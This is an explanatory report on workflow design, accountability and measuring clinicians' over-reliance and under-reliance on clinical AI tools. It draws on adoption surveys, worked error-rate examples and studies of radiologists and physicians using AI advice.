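# Designing workflows for clinical AI tools and assigning responsibility for them

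## What clinical AI tools do and who is involved

A clinical AI tool is software that produces a finding, risk score, draft text or recommendation for use in patient care, using a model learned from past examples rather than written as fixed rules. Hospitals and clinics run these tools on scans, readings and blood results in patients' charts, and recordings of consultations. Doctors and nurses also ask them questions directly.

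A clinical AI tool involves three parties besides the patient. The vendor, called the manufacturer or provider in some laws, develops or sells the tool. The institution (a hospital, clinic group or health system, called the "deployer" in some laws) chooses, configures and runs it. The clinician, who may be a doctor, nurse or other professional, receives the output and treats the patient. Designing a workflow means deciding when the output appears, who receives it and what that person must do next. Assigning responsibility means deciding which party is accountable for each of those steps and for the model itself.

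### Four kinds of output

Some tools analyze images, for example to mark a suspected cancer on a chest X-ray or to move a scan with a probable bleed to the top of the radiologist's queue. The radiologist can still examine the same image the software analyzed.

Risk alert software combines data already in the chart, such as heart rate, blood results and age, into a score for something that has not happened yet or that nobody has noticed, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or a return to hospital within a month. When the score crosses a set level, the software sends a message to a nurse or doctor, who can examine the patient but has no picture that shows the risk itself.

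A third type of output is drafted text. Ambient documentation tools record a consultation and turn the recording into a structured note. Other tools draft replies to patients' online messages, discharge instructions or summaries of long charts. Clinicians edit the draft and sign it, often with little besides their memory of the visit to check it against. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, points out that people retain information better when they have produced it themselves, so doctors who let software write the note may remember their patients less well.

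The last kind is an answer or recommendation from a large language model, a system trained on great quantities of text to produce text in reply. A clinician types a question about a dose or a puzzling set of symptoms and gets prose back, with references if the service specialises in medicine. The most widely used US service of this sort is OpenEvidence, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*

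One product may do several of these things. A chart summary that ends by suggesting a test is both a draft and a recommendation. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a background report for a meeting on the physician's role, describes newer systems that propose a hypothesis, then tests, then a plan. An error in the first step can affect all the later ones, and the result may still seem coherent.

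### From the vendor's model to the patient

For a sepsis alert on a general ward, the vendor chooses the patient records used to train the model and decides what counts as sepsis in them, which could be a billing code, a doctor's written diagnosis, or some combination of blood results and antibiotic orders. This definition matters because a model trained on billing codes learns to predict those codes, which may not match which patients have sepsis. The vendor also decides how many hours ahead the model should predict sepsis, and how much to tell the buyer about these choices.

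The institution then decides:

- which wards and patients the tool covers
- how high the score must be before an alert goes out
- who receives the alert, and whether it interrupts them or waits in a list
- what the recipient must do, and how soon
- whether anyone keeps a log of alerts and responses.

Its technical staff also connect the model to the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds charts, orders and results. If a nurse takes a blood pressure at eight o'clock and enters it at half past nine, the model uses an older reading for those ninety minutes.

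The company that sells a hospital its AI tools often also supplies its electronic health record (EHR) system. In 2023, 79% of US hospitals with predictive models used models from their EHR developer, according to survey results cited in *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a study of nurses' use of AI. Such a hospital may in effect have chosen its sepsis tool years earlier, when it chose its EHR system.

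The alert then reaches a clinician, who decides whether to open it, whether to examine the patient, and whether to order tests, start antibiotics or set the alert aside. The patient may get antibiotics sooner, get them for an infection that isn't there, or notice no difference because the team had already started treatment.

AHRQ calls the clinician at the end of this chain the "final filter" and adds that the clinician can often see little of how the model reached its conclusion. By this point, other people have set most of the conditions the clinician works under. The Digital Medicine Society similarly objects that the phrase "human in the loop" only describes a position in a workflow. It says that real oversight takes time, information and the authority to question the output, and that many current set-ups do not reliably provide these.

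A nurse or doctor can open a general-purpose chatbot on a phone without the hospital having chosen the tool, tested it or set limits on it. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), the US professional body for doctors, 71% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy with tools from outside their institution, against 42% for tools the institution supplied. Some hospitals have responded by providing tools themselves. Mount Sinai in New York announced in March 2026 that it would add OpenEvidence to its record system for doctors, nurses and pharmacists, as Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports.

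### Basic terms

Two of the terms below describe the tool, and the other four describe what people do with it.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags | Of 50 patients with sepsis the tool flags 40, a sensitivity of 80%. |
| Positive predictive value | The share of flagged patients who have the condition | Of 230 patients whom the tool flags, 40 have sepsis, a positive predictive value of about 17%. |
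| Over-reliance | Following the tool when it is wrong, in a case the clinician would have got right alone | A radiologist who would have spotted a small tumour unaided clears the X-ray because the software marked nothing. |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting or ignoring the tool when it is right, in a case the clinician gets wrong alone | A doctor who sees no sign of sepsis dismisses a correct alert and leaves the infection untreated. |
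| Automation bias | The tendency to accept automated output without enough checking | At the end of a long clinic, a doctor signs drafted notes after reading only the first lines. |
| Override | A clinician's decision not to follow the tool's output | A nurse finds that a loose sensor caused the alarming reading and closes the alert. |

A sepsis tool's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct, depends on how common sepsis is among the patients it screens. Suppose a hospital runs the tool on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis. The tool flags 40 of them and wrongly flags 20% of the 950 patients without sepsis, which makes 190 false alerts and 230 alerts in all. If the same tool were used on a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, with the same sensitivity and rate of false alerts, it would flag 8 true cases and 198 false ones. Its positive predictive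 value would fall from 17% to about 4%, and a nurse would find one real case in about 26 alerts instead of one in about six.

Automation bias is a disposition and a main cause of over-reliance, which occurs in a particular case. Even a careful doctor who checks everything can over-rely on a tool by following a plausible wrong answer. AHRQ notes that automation bias grows under time pressure and heavy workload, conditions that hospitals often buy these tools to relieve. It distinguishes the bias from automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system poorly, especially one that seldom fails.

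An override may be right or wrong, so a high override rate doesn't by itself show whether the clinicians or the tool is at fault. Over-reliance and under-reliance are harder to count than overrides because both depend on what the clinician would have decided without the tool, and ordinary care leaves no record of that.

### Accountability and liability

Accountability is the duty to answer for a task and its results, whether or not a court would award damages. Liability is the legal responsibility to compensate for harm. Suppose a hospital committee agrees to review the sepsis tool every three months but lets a year pass without a review. If no patient is harmed, there is probably nobody to compensate, but the committee still has to explain the missed reviews to the hospital. Accountability and liability can also fall on different people. For example, a hospital may have to pay for an employee's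 mistake even though no manager made it.

The American Medical Association asked 1,419 physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks had the best average rank, and 31% put them first. Liability depends on rules that differ from country to country, but an institution can assign accountability itself, in writing, before anything goes wrong. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, about three-quarters of US hospitals reported that several entities were accountable for evaluating their predictive AI, according to ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health technology policy. This could mean that the tools are reviewed thoroughly, or that each entity assumes another is doing the work.

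### How many hospitals and clinicians use them

Estimates of use depend heavily on who is surveyed and which tools count. ASTP found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their EHR in 2024. It counted any statistical or machine-learning model that classifies people or scores their risk, including the risk of missing an appointment, so not all of these tools are clinical. *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 86% of hospitals in larger systems used such models, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

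Generative AI, the kind that writes text, was at first less common than predictive AI. In 2024, 31.5% of 2,174 US hospitals had it in their EHR, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. A newer national study, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, reports that generative AI is now ahead.

The usual source on physicians' use of AI is the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 US physicians answered between January 15 and February 2. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81% use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The survey report doesn't quite support the 81% figure. Of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question on use, 72% picked at least one of 17 listed uses as part of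 their practice, and only they meet the report's definition of explicit use. The other 9 percentage points represent physicians who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered.

That is still a large rise from 38%, though the comparison is inexact because the 2023 survey had no "unsure" option, the list of uses has since grown, and the 2026 figures, unlike those from earlier years, include partly completed questionnaires.

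Physicians most often report using AI to summarize research and standards of care (39%, three times the 2024 share). Next are writing discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%), drafting replies to patients' messages (19%), and help with diagnosis (17%, up from 12%). Most of the reported use is therefore reading and writing, so the total for "AI use" is a poor measure of how often a model influences a diagnosis.

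TechTarget's *Survey* reports that Doximity, an online network for US health professionals, surveyed 3,151 of its physician members and put the figure at 63% in January 2026, up from 47% in April 2025. Physicians who join an online network may not be typical of the profession, and Doximity has a stake in the subject.

Usage logs avoid the problems of self-report. A *JAMA* study published in October 2026 examined 271 million queries that 952,008 US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions, and diagnosis made up 13.9% of the total. Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. TechTarget reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. A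 reference tool could help clinicians most outside their own field, but they are also least able to notice its mistakes there. The logs cover only one product, and three of the study's authors work for the company that makes it, which supplied the data but did not fund the research.

### Why accuracy in testing does not settle the effect on care

An accuracy test compares the tool's output with a reference answer, but the patient's care depends on what staff do with that output. On the first ward, the tool correctly flags 40 of 50 patients with sepsis. Suppose the team is already treating 25 of them when the alert arrives. Of the other 15, staff read the alert in time for 10, and the doctor overrides 4 of those alerts. The tool then leads to earlier treatment for 6 of the 50 patients, although its sensitivity is still 80% and staff have also dealt with 190 false alerts. These numbers are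 invented, but a hospital could considerably increase the number of patients treated earlier by changing who receives the alert, without changing the model.

Another weakness of language model tests is that their questions are often unlike those in practice. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) observes that evaluators have relied largely on hypothetical or exam-style questions. Its own blinded evaluation used 620 queries that physicians in 30 specialties had sent to OpenEvidence.

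The choice of test can change the size of the gap between products. A study in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 compared two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that OpenEvidence scored 89.6% on 500 questions in the style of the US licensing exam, while the best general model scored 97.4%. On 500 items measuring agreement with expert clinicians, the corresponding scores were 62.6 and 88 out of 100. Twelve clinicians, judging blind, also rated the general models higher on 100 real queries from physicians. The study did not measure patient outcomes, as Exame points out, and a letter in the same journal in September questioned how broadly its conclusions apply.

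Some tools do seem to have changed care. The Digital Medicine Society cites a study of 26 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service in which AI-supported stroke imaging was associated with a doubling of the rate of thrombectomy (the removal of a clot from a blocked artery) and with better function at discharge. Such results are scarce. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, charted 275 publications on diagnostic, predictive and decision-support AI and found workflow or process measures in only 13 (4.7%). Their screening favoured papers that mentioned prospective trials, deployment, economic value or reviews of evidence, so such measures are probably even rarer in the field as a whole.

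## Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Institutions can most easily measure how often their clinicians agree with a tool, but both agreement and overrides may be right or wrong. Even correct agreement doesn't show that the tool helped. A doctor who agrees with a correct sepsis alert may have already known about the sepsis, or may have missed it until the alert changed her mind.

Three measures of reliance show how much people follow a system's advice, but don't account for whether the person or the system was right. Researchers often report the first two, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's view of their own competence affects their use of AI advice, sets out as formulas. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the system's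 answer. For numerical answers such as risk estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a third measure, the weight of advice, which is how far people move toward the system's figure. A doctor who puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 30% has moved a quarter of the way.

Asking clinicians how much they trust a tool doesn't show whether they rely on it too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people's use of AI advice, points out that someone can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them. Others have to rely on a system they distrust.

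### Recording three answers

To separate good reliance from bad, an evaluator needs to know, for each case, the clinician's answer without the tool, the tool's answer, and the clinician's final answer. The evaluator also needs a reference answer to judge them against, which can be hard to get. Most conditions visible on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, so *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) used the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

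The most direct method is to have the clinician commit to an answer, then show the tool's output and allow a revision. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this method. But committing to an answer first may change how the clinician treats the advice, which researchers have studied in experiments on the order of advice.

Evaluators who use this method can also ask clinicians why they changed their minds. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) did so with radiology residents reading mammograms. When residents changed a rating, their reasons were split fairly evenly between noticing something they had overlooked until the AI pointed it out, trusting the AI more than their own first judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the usual reason was trust in the AI. A clinician who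 switches to the right answer may therefore have trusted the AI without looking at the image again.

A second method is to have each clinician read the same cases twice, once with the tool and once without, leaving enough time between readings for them to forget the cases. Agarwal and colleagues left at least two weeks. Clinicians don't have to commit to an answer before seeing the tool's output, but people sometimes give different answers to the same case on different days, and the evaluator may attribute those changes to the tool.

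The third method gives the tool to one group of clinicians and withholds it from another. Comparing the groups can show whether the tool raises or lowers average accuracy, but not which clinicians abandoned a correct answer after using it, because no clinician answers the same case both with and without the tool.

### The two error rates

With all three answers in hand, an evaluator can calculate two rates:

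- *o*, the over-reliance rate, is the share of "clinician right, tool wrong" cases that end wrong.
- *u*, the under-reliance rate, is the share of "clinician wrong, tool right" cases that end wrong.

Some papers report the complements instead. "Relative self-reliance" is 1 − *o*, and "relative AI reliance" is 1 − *u*.

Suppose clinicians and a tool each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, in 1,000 cases. Both are right in 740 cases, only the clinicians in 60, only the tool in 140, and neither in 60. Without the tool, the clinicians are right 80% of the time, and the tool by itself is right 88% of the time. The last two columns of the table show how many cases end with the correct answer under two pairs of rates.

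| Clinician alone | Tool | Cases | End right if *o* = 40%, *u* = 50% | End right if *o* = 20%, *u* = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 740 | 740 | 740 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 36 | 48 |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | 70 | 42 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | | **1,000** | **846 (84.6%)** | **830 (83.0%)** |

The same calculation as a formula is:

final accuracy = [740 + 60 × (1 − *o*) + 140 × (1 − *u*)] ÷ 1,000

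Both assume that clinicians don't change their answer when the tool agrees with them. This may not hold if a clinician has second thoughts for some other reason. Both also depend on the question being yes-or-no, because a clinician and a tool that are both wrong must then have given the same answer. With an open question such as "what is the diagnosis?", they can be wrong in different ways, and noticing the difference might lead the clinician to the right answer.

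In the example, halving over-reliance lowers accuracy. Training that makes clinicians more suspicious of the tool prevents errors in 12 of the 60 cases in which the tool is wrong, but causes errors in 28 of the 140 in which the tool is right and the clinicians are not. A fall of 20 points in *o* therefore offsets a rise of at most 8.6 points in *u*. If the 60 and the 140 were swapped, so that clinicians were more accurate than the tool, the same training would result in 16 more correct cases. Under-reliance therefore also needs to be measured in any attempt to lower over-reliance, such as the behavioural nudge that *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested in 72 physicians. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance as a separate measure and 8 reported under-reliance.

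The example also shows that groups with the same agreement and switch fractions can differ widely in accuracy. At *o* = 40% and *u* = 50%, clinicians switch to the tool's answer in 94 of the 200 disagreements and agree with it in 89.4% of all cases. A second group could also switch 94 times, but in all 60 disagreements where the tool is wrong and only 34 where it is right. Its accuracy would be 77.4%, worse than with no tool. A third group that switched 94 times, always correctly, would reach 89.4% accuracy.

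Readers should check how each paper defines over-reliance. Ten of the 22 studies used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts every wrong final answer that follows wrong advice, including those the person would have got wrong anyway. For the first pair of rates in the table, that definition gives an over-reliance rate of 70% (84 of the 120 cases where the tool is wrong) and an under-reliance rate of only 8% (70 of the 880 where it is right). This makes the clinicians seem far too trusting, even though their behavior hasn't changed.

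Accuracy gives every error the same weight, although some errors matter more to patients. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a radiologist should call a condition present when the odds of it exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is four times as harmful, the threshold is odds of one to four, or a probability of 20%. In the table's example, a hospital might accept 28 extra unnecessary follow-up scans to catch 12 more bleeds, even though accuracy falls. The hospital should therefore calculate *o* and *u* separately for missed cases and false alarms.

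Small audits can't support these measurements. With 1,000 cases, the estimate of *o* uses only 60, so at a true rate of 40% the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. With 100 cases, it would use about six, and one clinician's decision would change the estimate by about 17 points.

### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

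| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers misrated more than half of the mislabelled mammograms. The study doesn't give a value for *o* because every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 each reader would have rated correctly alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the study measured how readers responded to supposed AI advice, not to a tool in use.

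A pilot study published in July 2026 supplies some of the missing evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that a team led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham had 10 readers interpret mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. On cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Taken at face value, this means that with the tool they missed at least 45% of these cancers that they had caught without it, which is a rough lower bound on *o* for cancers the tool misses. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less.

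False alarms had no such effect. On normal mammograms that the tool wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Chen's team concluded that vendors should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks, but should do so without adding marks, because more marks lengthened reading times. The study had 10 readers and 60 cases, and the unaided reading always came first, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

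The pattern also doesn't hold for every kind of image. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers' share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers' share stayed at 63%. The effect of a false mark can evidently depend on the reader's experience, so a single over-reliance rate for a department may leave out most of what its managers need to know.

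### The Qazi trial of AI-trained physicians

Language models raise the same problem, but their output is harder to check against an image. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

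Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the rest received a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. According to MedPath, a site that carries the trial's registry entry, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and identifiable by a trained doctor. Three assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

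Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors.

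These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. That is a large effect in doctors who had recently taken a course on evaluating such output. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course helped. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but that hardly affects the result because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

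### Doctors who trusted a classification over their own evidence

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, published in July 2026, Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested whether clinicians notice a bad tool after using it for a while. They ran two experiments with doctors recruited through an online survey platform. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and learned immediately whether the patient recovered.

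In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of how they were labelled. Doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, so the wrong label led them to withhold the drug from patients who would have benefited. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. They rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

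In the second experiment the drug had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors still gave it to 78% of the patients the AI had labelled "highly sensitive" and 37% of the rest. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero. The labels can explain the 20-point difference, but not fully why doctors saw a substantial benefit in patients labelled less sensitive. Vinas and colleagues describe this as an illusion of causality, which tends to arise when most patients recover anyway.

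These experiments cannot be used to calculate *o* or *u*, because no doctor judged the patients without labels. But they give an institution reason to doubt that its clinicians will discover a tool's faults through experience, partly because clinicians who follow a tool see less evidence against it. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and so had very few patients to compare with the treated ones.

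In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues asked doctors how reliable they thought the classification was and what they thought of AI in general. Neither answer was significantly related to which patients they treated, which is another reason not to measure reliance with a trust questionnaire.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the label may have been reasonable at first. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI was validated, and medical training teaches people to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This defence is weaker for the final ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing whether each of 60 patients recovered.

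### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

There is also good evidence of under-reliance. In a study first circulated in July 2023, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients in four settings: the image alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI gave a probability for each possible condition, and its predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists.

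Clinical history improved the radiologists' average performance, but the AI predictions did not, even though the radiologists moved their own estimates toward the AI's. They did better with the AI when its predictions were very confident and worse when its predictions were uncertain. The AI also helped when the radiologists were unsure themselves and harmed their performance when they were confident.

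Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The first, which they call automation neglect, is that radiologists give the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgment. This mistake alone could not do harm, because a radiologist who moves only part of the way toward useful information still ends up better off. The second is that radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, when both come largely from the same image. If a faint shadow makes both the radiologist and the AI suspect pneumonia, the radiologist counts the shadow twice. This can make the radiologist's reading worse with the AI than without it.

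Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how these radiologists behaved, most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's output with their own judgment, many more cases would be best read with assistance. The result is therefore partly an argument for better training, and it is specific to this model and these readers.

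A smaller trial with a language model supports the same conclusion. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without the model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians who had the model must have left much of its help unused, though group scores can't show whether they rejected right answers or never asked the right questions.

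### Is following wrong advice a mistake?

A sceptic can reply to the Qazi trial, and to others like it, that wrong advice from any source misleads people, including advice from a textbook or a senior colleague. The sceptic can add that how much clinicians should defer to an adviser depends on how accurate it is compared with them. If the tool is usually better, a sensible clinician will follow it and will sometimes make errors as a result.

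The first part of this reply has some support. Vinas and colleagues had earlier run a similar experiment on anonymous internet users, without presenting the labels specifically as coming from an AI, and found the same pattern. None of the studies above compared wrong AI advice with equally wrong advice from a human colleague, so they cannot show that clinicians are more gullible toward AI than toward anyone else. Hospitals still have reason to worry, because a tool may repeat the same mistake in every department that uses it, while a colleague's mistake reaches only a few patients.

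A clinician who always copies the tool can be more accurate than one who sometimes overrides it. In the worked example, always copying would give an over-reliance rate of 100% and a final accuracy of 88%, higher than the accuracy from either pair of rates in the table. Something similar may have happened in the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. On the 40 mammograms with mixed advice, 28 suggestions were right and 12 were wrong, so copying every one would have given 70% correct ratings. Applying the published percentages to those suggestions gives about 62% correct for the inexperienced readers, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced, so the two less experienced groups would have done better to copy every suggestion.

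The gap in the Qazi trial is not a pure measure of over-reliance, although the registry entry treats it as a measure of automation bias. Suppose 100 doctors face one case that 70 of them would get right alone, with *o* at 20% and *u* at 50%. If they all get right advice, 15 of the other 30 correct themselves and 85 finish with the right answer. If they all get wrong advice, 14 of the 70 give up their right answer and 56 finish right. Of the 29-point gap, 14 points come from doctors misled by wrong advice and 15 from doctors who would have corrected themselves with right advice. The trial had no group without AI advice, so we can't tell how its actual gap divides between the two.

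Studies that include unaided readings avoid this problem, and they count against the sceptic by showing that clinicians do give up right answers because a tool disagrees. In Chen's mammography study, readers did much worse with the tool than alone on the cancers it missed, so a lack of help alone cannot explain the drop. The inexperienced readers of brain scans also did worse with the tool.

Whether clinicians should follow the tool depends on the case, and average relative accuracy is a poor guide. In the worked example, a clinician who could always tell whether they or the tool was right would reach 94%, six points better than blind copying. The physicians in the Qazi trial could see the case and, if the researchers judged the difficulty correctly, knew enough to spot the errors. Telling clinicians to trust the tool more, or less, only replaces under-reliance with over-reliance, or the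 reverse. A hospital that wants them to do better than copying the tool has to help them recognize when to follow it.

### What vignette studies cannot show about practice

Most of this evidence comes from vignettes (written descriptions of patients) or sets of old images. Such studies can establish that wrong advice causes errors, because the researcher controls the advice and knows the right answer, but they can't show how often this happens on a ward.

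The number of patients harmed depends on how often the tool is wrong when the clinician would have been right. If *o* is 40%, a tool that is wrong in 60 such cases per thousand causes 24 errors, and one that is wrong in 10 causes 4. But *o* may not stay at 40%. Clinicians may check less carefully when a tool seldom fails, or they may find a rare error more striking. A short experiment with many errors can't show which of these happens. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of their cases, and Dratsch and colleagues put them in 30% of their main set.

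An unusual case mix also changes how people read scans. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the test set contained a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening programme would. Radiologists reading it without AI caught markedly more cancers than the original screening readers had on the same examinations, but also raised markedly more false alarms. With AI support, their sensitivity fell by 7% and their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose by 28%. If the case mix alone can change behaviour this much, an over-reliance rate measured on such a set may not carry over to a normal clinic.

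Written cases also leave out some of the doctor's work, because someone has already asked the questions, examined the patient and decided which findings to mention. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomized studies of language models have used static cases or structured tasks like these, rather than advice given while the doctor is still gathering information. An early suggestion might change which questions the doctor asks, and a study that uses a fixed vignette can't measure that. Image studies can have the same weakness. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave clinicians text descriptions of breast images, so it couldn't test whether they would have seen the abnormality themselves.

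In practice, clinicians can order another test, ask a colleague or wait a day, any of which may catch an error. They also face interruptions, and few have the 12 minutes per case that the Qazi trial allowed. These differences have opposite effects, so a hospital can't assume that the laboratory rates are too high or too low for its own wards.

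## Studying the existing workflow before buying a tool

A hospital that starts from a product, because a vendor has demonstrated it or a government fund will pay for it, can end up with an accurate tool that changes nothing. It is safer to start from the care the hospital gives now and work through five steps before comparing products:

1. Name the clinical problem as something that happens to patients, with a number attached. "Patients with a suspicious chest X-ray wait 20 days for a CT scan" is a problem. "Radiology needs to modernise" isn't.
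2. Watch the present steps. Someone follows the work from start to finish, on busy days as well as quiet ones, times each step and asks staff where they get stuck. Written procedures tend to leave out the shortcuts that staff have invented.
3. Find the decision that could change. If doctors scan every patient with a certain symptom, a tool that predicts who needs a scan has no effect unless doctors are willing to skip some.
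4. Name the action each output should trigger, who takes it and how soon. This includes what happens when the tool gives no answer.
5. Check that the staff, time and equipment for that action exist.

In a hypothetical example, the hospital times each step of the 20-day wait and finds that six days pass before a radiologist reads the X-ray, two more before the referral goes through, and twelve more before the scan. Software that moves suspicious X-rays to the top of the radiologist's list might cut the six days to one. If the twelve days are just the notice that patients get of their appointment, they will have their scans five days sooner. But if the scanner is fully booked, they will spend those five days waiting in its queue instead.

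In the second case, the hospital should spend the money on scanning hours, not software, for now. A hospital also shouldn't buy a tool if it wouldn't change any decisions, if the hospital's images or records are too poor for it, or if something simpler would work, such as letting radiographers phone the radiologist when they see an obvious mass. Cost can also rule out a purchase, but hospitals will usually have to do the calculation themselves. Xu and colleagues found formal economic evaluations in only 4 of the 275 publications they charted, and note that such evaluations often leave out the cost of implementation.

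### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year but had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 report in MIT Technology Review. A Google model could detect the disease in a photograph of the eye with over 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result within ten minutes.

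*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines what happened when nurses used the system. Over eight months, the team regularly visited 11 clinics, where they interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. A separate study measured the model's accuracy at the same time.

Before the tool arrived, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes and made a first assessment, and an eye doctor elsewhere decided whether the patient needed a referral. Nurses usually emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks and got results one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking images by instant message instead and got an answer within days, occasionally within hours. The tool could therefore save the most time on images that looked normal to the nurse, where speed matters less unless the nurse has missed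 something.

Most of the nurses felt they could tell when an eye was diseased but not how severe the disease was. Several hoped the tool would teach them, or would back them up with doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. Testing the tool's accuracy would not have revealed these hopes.

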